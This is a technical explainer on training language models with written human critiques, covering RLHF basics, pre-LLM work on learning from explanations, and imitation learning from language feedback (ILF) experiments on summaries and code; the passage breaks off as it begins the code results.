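# Training language models on written human critiques: imitating revisions, conditioning on feedback, and comparison with preference labels

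## What is a written critique as a training signal?

A written critique, also called language feedback, is free-form text that explains what is wrong with a particular output of a language model or how to improve it. Since about 2022, several research groups have used critiques to train models, adjusting a model's weights so that it makes the same kind of mistake less often. Most other training on human judgement uses a score or a choice between two outputs. A critique can contain much more information than either, but standard training algorithms cannot use it directly.

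Hired annotators wrote the critiques in the early experiments, but a strong model writes them in much of the work from 2025 onwards. A result about "feedback" may therefore not be about human feedback.

### How training changes a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

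P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The software produces an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to many answers, so the model can be treated as a probability distribution over answers. Researchers call a model in training the policy and write it π(y | x), the probability of output y given prompt x. All the methods below move probability from some outputs to others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a textbook account of the main ones.

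Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of these methods. Somebody supplies a prompt and a target output, and the loss is −log π(target | prompt), summed over the target's tokens. Each update moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of this loss, which makes the target more probable. The method needs a finished target text.

A preference label records which of two outputs to the same prompt a person judged better, and it needs no target output. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, usually another copy of the language model that outputs a numerical score, to give preferred outputs higher scores. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the predicted probability that a person prefers output A to output B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

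Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. In the three-stage recipe that Lambert traces to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model, developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on preference labels. In the third stage, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so optimizing too hard against it produces answers that score well but are not good. Developers therefore keep the language model close to a saved earlier copy of itself.

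The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL(P‖Q) is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when Q gives little probability to outputs that are likely under P. Its value depends on the order of P and Q. If P gives two programs 50% each and Q gives them 90% and 10%, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

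Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from the policy, scores them with a reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) did this with 64 summaries at a time in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. The policy needs no further training, but each answer requires generating 64 outputs.

### One fault, four signals

A small Python function from Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, shows how a critique differs from the other signals. The task asks for the sum of every other element of a list, starting with the first. The model's draft (its first output, on which a person then comments) adds up everything:

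```
def sum_every_other(lst):
    return sum(lst)
```

For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the right answer is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, but the draft returns 15. A trainer could respond in four ways.

| Signal | What it looks like for this draft | How training can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail score | 0 | As a reward |
| Preference label | "The other program is better" | As one example for a reward model |
| Corrected program | `return sum(lst[::2])` | As a target for supervised fine-tuning |
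| Critique | "Slice the list with step 2 before summing" | Not directly |

The pass/fail score takes almost no human effort per draft once somebody has written the tests, but it carries only one bit. A zero does not show whether the model misread the task, made a syntax error or chose the wrong function. The score is also only as reliable as the tests. The faulty function returns the right answer on a list with one element, so a test that used only such a list would miss the error. On hard tasks every draft may fail, and the score then gives a learning algorithm no way to tell a near miss from nonsense. Chen and colleagues had CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open code model of the time, write 30 programs for each of the 974 beginner-level Python problems in MBPP. On 321 of the problems, all 30 programs failed.

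To produce a preference label, a person reads two programs and picks one. Suppose the other program is `sum(lst[1::2])`, which sums every other element but starts from the second. It returns 6, which is also wrong, but a person might well prefer it because slicing is the right idea. The training data records only the choice, again at most one bit, so a reward model has to infer the reasons from patterns across many choices. The choices are also noisy. When Scheurer and colleagues had annotators compare summaries of Reddit posts, two annotators agreed on 70% of the comparisons selected to check agreement.

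Writing the corrected program takes the most work, because the person has to find the fault, repair it and check the repair. The result is a complete answer that can be used directly for training, but it doesn't show which part mattered. The corrected program differs from the draft by five characters, and the ordinary fine-tuning loss treats them like all the others. A single target program also doesn't show that a loop over the even positions would have been just as correct.

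With a critique, the person still has to read the draft and find the fault, but then writes a sentence or two instead of code. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report of the same code experiments, includes the instructions given to annotators. Annotators had to write roughly one to four sentences covering both what was wrong and how to fix it. Under the instructions, a comment was bad if it gave only the fix or if it spelled out the replacement line of code. Without that second rule, a critique would be a correction with some words around it. Even with the rule, the difference can be small. Anybody who knows Python can turn "slice with step 2" into `lst[::2]`, so in this example the critique contains nearly everything the corrected program does. It can also contain a diagnosis that the corrected program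 lacks, which here is that the draft sums every element when the task called for every other one. A model could make that mistake in many other functions.

The published figures don't show how much cheaper a critique is than a correction, because they don't separate the cost of critiques from that of other work. Chen and colleagues paid $23 per sample on average, which covered both the critique and a human repair. A sample took 27 minutes, which seems long for beginners' exercises. In the summary experiments of Scheurer and colleagues, the same worker compared two summaries, criticised a third and wrote an ideal one, and the reported cost of about $40,000 also included the human evaluations.

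### From text to a gradient

To compute a gradient, a training algorithm needs a number that depends on the model's own probabilities. A corrected program provides one directly, the log-probability of its tokens. A score provides one too, because the algorithm can use it to weight the log-probability of the draft. A critique is neither a target output nor a score. A model fine-tuned to produce the critique after the task description would learn to answer a request for a function with criticism of one. To turn the critique into a score, a person or another model would have to rate how bad "sums every element" is.

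A person or model also has to interpret the critique, and real critiques are rough. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the faulty program was meant to return the angle of a complex number, and the annotator wrote that "we have to replace, by + and the code is fine". The advice is correct, but a reader needs to see the program to work out that the comma is the character to be replaced.

A user who asks for a new function will not have a critique to supply with the request, so the measure that matters in deployment is first-attempt accuracy, the rate at which outputs drawn from π(y | x) are correct when the prompt x contains only the task. Showing a capable model its draft with a critique may well produce a better second attempt, but it does not change the weights. The critique can help on the next task only if training incorporates its content into the weights.

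Including critiques in training does not by itself teach a model to do better without them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models on whole exchanges of attempt, critique and second attempt. The critiques came from a feedback provider they call a judge. This training alone improved the second attempts but did little for the first ones. They explain that the objective rewards good answers in the conversation without specifying the role of the critique, and would still be well defined if meaningless tokens replaced it. They also note that some text feedback remains available in use, since a model with the right tools can still obtain error messages from running code. Comments from people are mostly unavailable at that stage.

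Researchers have converted critiques into weight updates in three main ways. The first is to have a model revise the draft using the critique, then fine-tune on the revision with only the task in the prompt, as in Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). The second is to train the model to produce outputs with the feedback they received in the prompt, then ask for an output with favourable feedback when the model is in use. The third is to derive from the critique something that existing algorithms accept, such as a preference pair, a marked stretch of bad text or a reward.

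Each of these methods loses some of the information in a critique. Fine-tuning on a revision trains the model on the repaired program but leaves out the diagnosis that led to it. Conditioning keeps the critique's words, but the model must connect them to the right features of the output. Reducing a critique to a pair or a score can leave only a single bit of information, the same limitation that makes preference labels unsatisfying. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, lists this last loss among the recurring mismatches between the feedback developers collect and how they train on it.

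### The case for feedback in words

One reason proponents give for training on written critiques is that people already correct each other in words. Song and colleagues say that users routinely criticise chatbot answers and that humans teach mainly through language. If so, much of the raw material already exists, without anybody designing a rating form. This is plausible, but they state it without measuring it.

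They also see critiques as a useful middle ground. A critique is more informative than a score, because it can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix, and it takes less work to write than a full demonstration. Chen and colleagues add that a critique responds to something the model did, while the text a language model first trains on is other people's writing and contains no reaction to the model's own mistakes.

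Whether a critique is more informative than a label depends on what one wants to learn. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators gave each pair of responses a preference, a score and written comments. A single annotator's binary choice supplied most of the information needed to recover which response the majority preferred, and the comments added only a little. This test favours the labels, because the majority preference is itself derived from such choices. The analysis also reduced the comments to the output of a small sentence-embedding model, which probably missed some of their meaning. The comments did help to predict how strongly an annotator preferred one response. Critiques may be of little use to a developer who only wants to know which of two answers people like, but a binary label is almost no help in finding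 out why `sum(lst)` failed.

The most far-reaching argument for critiques is that judging an output can be easier than producing one. Chen and colleagues observe that repairing a program may involve restructuring it, reading documentation and running tests, while a critic only has to explain at a high level what is wrong and how to fix it. They describe the approach as a weak version of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisors could not easily do themselves. A person might improve a model's performance on a task by evaluating its attempts, without writing a solution.

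They assume the premise, though, and it will hold better for some tasks than for others. In the list example, finding the fault takes most of the effort, and typing five characters is hardly more trouble than writing a sentence about them. The saving should be larger where the fault is easy to see and the repair is long, as in a report that leaves out the one figure the reader asked for. With a subtle error in a long proof, there could be no saving, because a critic who cannot find the error has nothing useful to write.

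## How did models learn from explanations and verbal feedback before large language models?

Between 2016 and 2021, several research groups trained models on people's written comments on labels and answers. Most of these models could only choose from a list of answers or assign one of a few labels. The experiments already raised the main doubt about written feedback, which is whether it adds anything to the correct answers that usually come with it.

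Many of these texts were explanations, not critiques. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) uses "explanation" for a person's answer when asked why an example has its label. An annotator can write one without seeing a model's output, whereas a critique always responds to a particular output. For example, "The words 'her husband' come right before the second name" explains why a sentence describes a married couple, while "You gave a person's name, but I asked for a genre" criticises an answer. An explanation normally comes with a correct label, which a model can already train on, so an experimenter has to check whether adding the explanation improves on training with the label alone. A critique may come without a correct output.

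### Predicting the teacher's reply

In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) trained a model to predict how a teacher would reply to an answer. In one task, the model reads a short story in which Mary ends up in the kitchen. The teacher asks where Mary is, the learner answers "bedroom", and the teacher replies "No, the answer is kitchen". A program generated these replies from templates, including six ways of saying yes and six ways of saying no.

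The model was a memory network, which stores each sentence of the story as a vector and retrieves the ones that best match the question. Weston's method, forward prediction, works in four steps:

1. The network combines the question and the relevant sentences into a vector u.
2. It compares u with the vector yᵢ of every candidate answer, which gives each candidate a probability pᵢ.
3. It adds a learned marker vector β to the answer a that the learner actually gave, then averages over all candidates: o = Σ pᵢyᵢ + pₐβ.
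4. It uses o and u to predict the teacher's reply from a list of possible replies. The loss is −log of the probability of the real reply, and its gradient adjusts every earlier step.

After training, the network skips the last two steps and answers a new question without feedback, choosing the candidate with the highest pᵢ.

This loss doesn't directly reward correct answers. The method works because the size of the term pₐβ depends on the probability the network assigns to the learner's answer. Suppose the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 90% and "bedroom" 2%. Then o contains a lot of the marker if the learner answered "kitchen" and very little if the learner answered "bedroom", and the later layers can learn to predict "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second. If the network gave every room the same probability, the amount of marker would be the same in both cases, and the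 network couldn't use it to predict the reply. To predict replies well, the network therefore has to learn to identify Mary's location, even though it has no information that "yes" is better than "no". When the reply includes a correction, the network also has to predict the word "kitchen".

Weston generated the learner's answers from a fixed policy that was right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. In one version, the teacher supplied the right answer after each mistake but never gave a numerical reward. Forward prediction reached 98–100% accuracy on the story questions in this version. Reward-based imitation, which trains only on rewarded answers, had no examples to train on and scored 20–29%. On about 96,000 questions about films, forward prediction scored 53–60% and reward-based imitation 21–22%, while ordinary training on correct answers reached 80%.

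Accuracy depended heavily on the content of the replies. With a learner that was right 1% of the time, forward prediction scored 30% on the story questions when the teacher said only yes or no, 66% when the teacher gave a hint such as "they are downstairs", and 99% when the teacher gave the answer. The low yes/no score is unsurprising, because a network can predict almost all of these replies by always guessing "no". The strong results came mostly from replies that contained the answer, so they are weak evidence that a model can learn from general criticism. Weston also noted that the wrong answers were evenly spread, which may have made learning easier. With yes/no replies and a learner that was right half the time, accuracy fell from 93% to 68% when half of the wrong answers were "bathroom".

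In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) repeated the film experiment with people as the teachers. They trained a memory network on 1,000 questions with known answers, then had it answer 10,000 more. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote a short response to each answer. Their comments varied much more than the templates. For example, when the network answered a question about a film's genre with an actor's name, one worker wrote, "Remember the question asked for a genre not name."

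The starting network answered 33.3% of test questions correctly. Forward prediction on the workers' comments scored 35.8%, and combining it with imitation of the original 1,000 answers scored 43.1%. Adding a numerical reward for every correct answer raised the combined score only to 44.1%. Training on 5,000 questions with their correct answers scored 42.9%, so comments on 10,000 answers helped about as much as 4,000 extra correct answers. The workers could see the correct answers as they wrote, so Li and colleagues could have trained on those answers directly. A network trained on 10,000 of them scored 47.6%.

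They also found that forward prediction can stop working once the model becomes accurate. In a simulated version of the story task, they repeatedly trained the model to convergence and then collected a full new set of replies to its answers. Accuracy over six rounds was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. When the model was nearly always right, almost every reply was positive, so it learned to predict the same reply whatever the answer. Accuracy stayed at 95% or above when they balanced the types of reply in training or had the model answer at random half the time. Researchers have since revived forward prediction for reinforcement learning with large language models.

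### Turning explanations into labelling rules

With forward prediction, the network has to learn what the words mean. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) instead translated each explanation into a small program. Its system, BabbleLabble, was for relation extraction, where a classifier decides whether a sentence asserts a certain relation between two things it mentions. In the Spouse task, the classifier decides whether the sentence says that two named people are married.

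An annotator labels a sentence and gives a reason, such as "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." A semantic parser, software that turns a sentence into a formal expression, converts the reason into candidate rules. Each rule labels a sentence "yes" or "no", or leaves it unlabeled. The parser uses 200 handwritten grammar templates and often parses explanations incorrectly. It produced 156 candidate rules from 30 explanations for the Spouse task, and only 10% of the rules were correct.

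Filters then removed most of the bad rules. A rule had to give the right label to the sentence its explanation was about, and it could not give every sentence the same label or duplicate another rule. When several rules from one explanation passed, the system kept the one that applied to the fewest sentences. In the Spouse task, 19 rules remained, and 84% of them were correct.

The system ran the surviving rules on thousands of unlabelled sentences. Since the rules disagreed, it estimated how reliable each one was with a model of this form:

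P(votes, true labels) ∝ exp( Σᵢⱼ [ aᵢ · 1(rule i votes on sentence j) + bᵢ · 1(that vote is correct) ] )

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The true labels are unknown, so the fitting procedure sums over all possible labels and picks the weights that make the observed votes most probable. A rule that often conflicts with the others gets a small bᵢ and has less influence. The resulting probabilistic labels were then used to train an ordinary classifier, which could learn clues that no annotator had mentioned. For a task about chemicals that cause diseases, it gave a high weight to the phrase "could produce a", which appeared in none of the explanations.

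Hancock and colleagues compared classifiers built from 30 explanations with classifiers trained on individually labelled sentences. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive decisions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task | F1 from 30 explanations | F1 from labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 50.1 | 41.8 with 3,000 labels, 55.0 with 10,000 |
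| Disease | 42.3 | 41.9 with 1,000 labels, 44.5 with 3,000 |
| Protein | 47.3 | 46.8 with 150 labels, 51.0 with 300 |

The reported speedup of 5 to 100 times counts inputs, not time. Collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels, so explanations still reduced collection time about 2.5-fold for Protein and more than 50-fold for Spouse. They lost their advantage once there were enough labels. With 1,000 labels, the Protein classifier reached 57.6.

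The people who wrote the explanations tailored them, to varying degrees, to the parser. Annotators received a list of the concepts the grammar covered, with examples. The grammar's designers had also collected 500 Spouse explanations beforehand to decide what it should cover, and Spouse is the task with the largest saving. For Disease, someone translated existing Python rules into English, which the parser then turned back into code. This tailoring probably helps explain why a perfect parser, simulated by hand, raised the average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8. The comparison doesn't test how well the system would handle explanations from people who had never seen the list. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) makes the related point that a more accurate parser would let people write looser and more informative explanations.

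### Explanations as targets and inputs

Other researchers gave explanations to neural networks as plain text, without a parser. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether learning to write explanations improves a classifier. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Mechanical Turk workers saw the correct label for each of about 570,000 sentence pairs and wrote why it was right. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick, and the second describes the adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the contradiction by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

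Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label and generate the explanation from the same internal representation of the two sentences. The loss was a weighted sum:

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

With α = 0.6, the best setting in validation, test accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. The researchers also marked the first 100 test examples by hand. Where the network had predicted the right label, only about 35% of its explanations were correct. It had evidently learned to classify the sentences without depending on an ability to explain them.

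In another design, one network wrote an explanation and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to about 81.6%, although more of the explanations were correct, up to 64% in the best version. The errors came mainly from the first network, since the second chose the right label 96.83% of the time when given explanations written by people.

That last figure is also a reason for caution about experiments that give a model human explanations at test time. People often reveal the label when they explain it, so the model may score well because a person has in effect labelled the test data. Hase and Bansal call this label leakage.

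The explanations did help a little on some other tasks. When Camburu and colleagues reused the network's sentence representations on ten other tasks, the version trained with explanations did significantly better on four and worse on one. On two other datasets of the same kind as the original, it gained less than 0.3 percentage points.

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, benefited much more from language by making the model's decisions depend on it. In one of their tasks, string editing, the model receives five examples of words changed by a hidden rule and has to change a sixth word the same way. Mechanical Turk workers described the rules for 3,000 training tasks in their own words. Andreas and colleagues trained one network to apply a written description to a new word, and another to propose descriptions from examples. On a new task, with no human description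 available, the system proposed 100 descriptions, kept the one that best reproduced the five examples, and applied it to the sixth word.

This system got 76% of the test cases exactly right, compared with 62% for a similar network that didn't use language. A network that learned to produce descriptions only as an extra target scored 59%, in line with the disappointing result on e-SNLI. Much of the gain came from searching over many descriptions. On validation data, the system scored 66% with a single proposed description, no better than the network without language, and 80% when it chose from 100. It scored only 75% with the workers' own descriptions, some of which were like "I have no idea". The descriptions were useful because the system could test them against examples, which it couldn't do with a comment like "the tone is too formal".

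Hase and Bansal tried to work out when explanations help at all. They sorted earlier methods by whether an explanation serves as a target, as an input or as a prior, meaning a constraint on which models the training favours. Rules parsed from explanations belong with the priors. They report that none of the earlier studies that used written explanations as targets had improved performance on the task itself. They considered inputs more promising, but a deployed model usually has no human explanation for the case in front of it. Their solution was to retrieve explanations of earlier, similar cases:

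P(y | x) = Σₑ P(y | x, e) · P(e | x)

The model finds the explanations e most relevant to the new input x, uses each one to predict the label y, and weights the predictions by relevance.

They tested this on an artificial task. Each input is a row of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one particular integer appears more often than another. An index number at the start of the row determines which two integers to compare, and a computer-generated explanation links the index number to those integers. With 5,000 training examples and 500 different index numbers, the model scored about 62% without explanations and above 98% with retrieved ones. Even with 50,000 examples, it reached only 87% without explanations. Retrieval depended on an easy link between a case and its explanation, though. When they removed the index number from the inputs, accuracy dropped from 98.6% to 54.7%.

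On three real datasets with human explanations, including e-SNLI, retrieval did not improve results. The paper suggests that a pretrained model may already know what an explanation states, or be able to infer it from the input. For example, a model trained on a large amount of English text probably already knows that "Not all babies are blonde", an explanation from e-SNLI. The artificial task, by contrast, was built so that the explanations contained information that was hard to get any other way.

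### Feedback on generated output

A few groups used critiques. Ling and Fidler (2017), in *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, had people comment on a model's image captions. A separate feedback network used the comments to compute a reward, which trained the captioning model by reinforcement learning. This model learned to write better captions than one given captions that people had written independently. The result is early evidence for criticising a model's own output over supplying more examples of good work. The method also required a network designed specifically to connect comments with phrases in captions.

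In *Speak to your Parser*, Elgohary, Hosseini and Hassan Awadallah (2020) collected critiques of faulty database queries. The queries came from Seq2Struct, a model that translates English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It matched the reference query on only 42.94% of development questions, according to *Correcting Semantic Parses with Natural Language through Dynamic Schema Encoding* (2023). Since a typical user can't read SQL, a rule-based template turned each faulty query into an English description. Annotators read the question and the description, then wrote what needed to change. The resulting dataset, SPLASH, has 9,314 pairs of questions and feedback, according to *NL-EDIT* (2021).

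The model had to produce a corrected query from the question, the faulty query and the feedback. Elgohary and colleagues' best model succeeded 25.1% of the time, while they estimated that people would succeed 81.5% of the time. The feedback was evidently good enough in most cases, but the models usually failed to use it. Even a perfect model would have needed the user's comment each time, because Elgohary and colleagues trained their models to repair queries rather than to write better ones at the first attempt.

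A chatbot could also gather training data from its own conversations. The best-known example is *Feed Yourself, Chatbot!* (2019), by a team that again included Braden Hancock. According to *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021), the chatbot turned conversations that were going well into new examples and kept retraining on them. When it estimated that a user was dissatisfied, it asked for feedback, and it was also trained to predict that feedback, much as in Weston's forward prediction.

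In most of these projects, the researchers had to build a new component to connect people's words to the model's behaviour. Weston's network could only score answers and replies from fixed lists, BabbleLabble needed its grammar, and Ling and Fidler needed their feedback network. None of these systems could have used a critique of a summary. *Teach me how to Label* began to move away from this approach by replacing the handwritten parser with a text-to-text transformer, a pretrained network that takes in any text and produces text. Once such models could revise a draft on request, methods like ILF could use the revision as the training target.

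Hase and Bansal's doubt still applies to better pretrained models, and may apply more strongly, because a model that has enough knowledge to use a comment is also more likely to have already learned the information in it.

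## How does training on critique-guided revisions work?

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) is the best-known form of refine-then-imitate training, in which a model learns to produce critique-guided revisions when given only the task.

People wrote the critiques in the main ILF experiments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried an early version with 100 critiques they had written themselves. For the later experiments, the same group hired annotators to critique about 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts and nearly 200 short Python programs.

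### One round of ILF

Let x be the task, y₀ the draft, f the critique and π the model in training. A reviser ρ, which can be the same model or a different one, writes the revisions. A round has five steps:

1. Draw a draft from the model: y₀ ~ π(y | x).
2. Have a person read the task and the draft and write a critique f.
3. Draw N revisions from the reviser: y₁, …, y_N ~ ρ(y | x, y₀, f).
4. Select one revision y*, or discard the whole set.
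5. After collecting many pairs (x, y*), fine-tune the model on them with the loss −Σ log π(y* | x).

The fine-tuned model can then write the drafts for another round.

In the earlier example of summing every other element of a list, the draft y₀ is `sum(lst)`, which fails its tests and goes to an annotator. The annotator's critique suggests slicing the list in steps of 2. The reviser reads the task, the draft and the critique, then writes several new programs. One might be `sum(lst[::2])`, which is correct and passes the tests. Another might be `sum(lst[:2])`, a misreading of the critique that adds only the first two elements and fails the tests.

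The resulting training example consists of the task description and the program containing `sum(lst[::2])`, without the draft or the annotator's comment.

The critique therefore affects training only through the revision. If a reviser ignored the critique but still wrote `sum(lst[::2])`, the training example would be the same. Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF as a rough way of moving the model towards an ideal distribution in which better outputs are more probable, but in practice it is supervised fine-tuning on critique-guided revisions.

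The summary and code experiments filled in the steps differently.

| | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the drafts | text-davinci-001 | CodeGen-Mono 6.1B |
| Content of the critique | The most important shortcoming | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Reviser | text-davinci-001, with instructions | A second copy of CodeGen-Mono, trained to revise |
| Revisions per draft | 5 | 30 |
| Selector | text-davinci-001, answering questions | Unit tests |
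| Model trained on the revisions | GPT-3 175B | CodeGen-Mono 6.1B |

In the summary experiments, text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, wrote the drafts. Customers could not fine-tune it further, so Scheurer and colleagues trained the original GPT-3 instead. The annotators had therefore criticised the mistakes of a closely related model, not the one being trained. Only the code experiments fully match the idea of correcting a model's own errors.

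The model that revises the text has to be fairly capable. Scheurer and colleagues tested this with a simple task, using computer-generated instructions to remove certain offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the version with 6.7 billion. They used only the largest models after that.

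### Selecting a revision

Many revisions are bad, so the quality of the training data depends heavily on the selector. For code, Chen and colleagues used unit tests, which run a program on particular inputs and compare the results with known answers. Before annotation, they used the tests to find tasks the model had failed, since a working program needs no critique. After revision, they kept only programs that passed the tests, choosing one at random when several revisions of the same draft passed.

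No comparable test exists for a summary. Scheurer and colleagues assumed that every draft had room for improvement, and had text-davinci-001 judge the revisions. Its prompt contained the post, the draft, the critique and one revision, along with a question such as whether the new summary incorporates the feedback. The score came from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

R = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

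If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 30% and "No" 10%, the score is 0.75. The wording of the question can change these probabilities, so Scheurer and colleagues averaged the score over five prompts and kept the revision with the highest average.

Human evaluators preferred the selected revision to a randomly chosen one 56.0% of the time (standard error 3.0 points), slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Individually, the five prompts scored between 50.0% and 58.0%, so averaging mainly protected against picking a bad prompt.

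Simply choosing the longest revision did better, at 65.0%. Annotators had mostly complained that the drafts left out important information, and a longer summary can include more of it. The length rule was fairly safe because no summary could exceed 48 tokens. It would be a poor rule without a length limit, and Scheurer and colleagues treated it as a heuristic for this task only.

The 2022 version instead selected revisions with a text-embedding model, which converts passages into vectors so that those with similar meanings have similar vectors. Scheurer and colleagues drew 20 revisions of each draft and kept the one whose vector was closest to the critique's. This makes sense for a comment like "mention that she has already apologised", because a good revision will contain much the same words, but it makes little sense for "this is too vague". The method worked with the researchers' own critiques,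 which often described what the summary should contain. With the hired annotators' more varied comments, the revisions it selected won only 48.3% of comparisons with randomly chosen ones.

Unit tests are a much more reliable check on quality, but they don't refer to the critique. The yes/no questions do refer to it, but the model that answered them was a mediocre judge.

### Results on summaries

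For the main summary study, Scheurer and colleagues selected 31 annotators and asked them to describe the single most important shortcoming of each draft as briefly as possible. The comments averaged about 20 tokens. Of these comments, 77% concerned missing information, 16% factual errors and 5% lack of coherence. The annotators also wrote their own summary of every post, and evaluators preferred these to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time.

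The researchers could therefore fine-tune GPT-3 separately on three sets of summaries of the same posts: the selected revisions, the annotators' summaries and the unrevised drafts. They then had each model summarise 698 new posts, and evaluators ranked the results alongside a human-written summary. The win rate is the share of posts on which evaluators preferred the model's summary to the human one, with ties counting as half, so 50% would mean they favoured neither overall. The later evaluation in the table ranked the same summaries against a different set of competitors.

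| Training with 5,000 posts | Win rate, main evaluation | Win rate, later evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on selected revisions (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 on drafts | 27.3% | not included |
| text-davinci-001, no further training | 22.5% | not included |

ILF beat text-davinci-001 by 8.8 points, but not all of that margin came from the critiques. GPT-3 trained on its own unrevised drafts already beat text-davinci-001 by 4.8 points. Replacing the drafts with revisions added the other 4.0 points.

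ILF's lead over training on human summaries is less certain. It was 2.4 points in the main evaluation, where each figure has a standard error of 1.7, and only 0.6 points in the later one. The ILF summaries scored almost five points higher in the later evaluation, which Scheurer and colleagues attribute to the different competitors and to noise between annotators. They also report that ILF did at least as well as training on human summaries with 100 and 1,000 training posts. Revisions were probably about as useful as human demonstrations. ILF matched human writers, at 50.8%, only when a reward model trained on preference labels chose the best of 64 summaries.

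Even with equal results, using critiques would be attractive if they were much quicker to write than summaries. Scheurer and colleagues timed the two tasks separately on a small set of posts. Critiques took 183 seconds on average and summaries 196 seconds, so critiques took about 7% less time. The true difference may be larger, because annotators wrote their summary last, after reading the post and considering what another summary lacked. Writing a critique instead is also less likely to be much quicker when the text is as short as a 48-token summary.

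The revisions worked surprisingly well, given that they were worse summaries than the human-written ones. In a separate comparison, evaluators preferred the human summaries to the drafts 83.2% of the time and the selected revisions to the drafts 69.1% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the revisions worked well because GPT-3 could imitate them more easily. Before any fine-tuning, its average loss per token was 1.61 on the human summaries, 1.37 on the revisions and 1.19 on the drafts, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 20%, 25% and 30%. A model fine-tuned on revisions also predicted new revisions better than a model fine-tuned on human summaries predicted new human summaries.

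Ease of imitation can't be the whole explanation, since the drafts were the easiest to imitate but produced the weakest of the three fine-tuned models. The revisions may have combined quality and familiarity well. Text from a related model also tends to have a low loss, whether or not GPT-3 can learn much from it.

If revisions are closer to what the model already writes, one might expect training on them to change it less. Scheurer and colleagues found the opposite when they measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and the original GPT-3:

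| Training targets | KL(fine-tuned‖original) | KL(original‖fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected revisions | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Drafts | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Human summaries | 0.55 | 0.12 |

They write that human summaries produced the second-largest change, which does not match these figures, but revisions produced the largest change either way. They suggest that this larger change may be partly responsible for the larger gains. That is hard to judge from this test because it used 64-token texts that the models generated without a prompt. It measures how much the models' general writing changed, which may be quite different from how much their summaries changed.

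Scheurer and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 to read a post and a draft, then write both a critique and a revision, in that order. On drafts by text-davinci-001, this model's win rate was 26.1%, compared with 36.0% for ordinary ILF in the same evaluation. They think the combined task was harder to learn, and that a better model or more data might have helped.

### The failure with 100 critiques

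ILF needed far more critiques than the first experiment had suggested. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues reported a win rate against human summaries of 51% for ILF with 100 critiques, 44% for training on drafts and 35% for the untuned instruction model. In 2023, the ILF model trained on 100 posts won 19.6% of its comparisons with human summaries. Training on 100 drafts gave the same win rate, and text-davinci-001 did better without any further training.

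Part of the difference arises because the 2022 models were compared with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, which are easier to beat. But easier comparison summaries raise every model's win rate, so they do not explain why ILF had a higher win rate than the untuned model in 2022 and a lower one in 2023.

Scheurer and colleagues list several other possible causes, including new prompts, new training settings and the change of selector. The most interesting is the change in who wrote the critiques. In 2022 the researchers wrote them, with instructions to say how to improve the summary, and also judged the final results. The hired annotators in the larger study could criticise a summary without suggesting a remedy. The 2022 test also used only 100 posts, so its win rates had standard errors of about 5 points. For these reasons the larger study is better evidence, and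 it suggests that 100 ordinary critiques were too few.

### Results on code

The code experiments succeeded with a similarly small number of critiques. Chen and colleagues used the MBPP problems, each of which has a reference solution and three unit tests. They put one of the tests in the task description, to make the expected format clear, and divided the problems by number:

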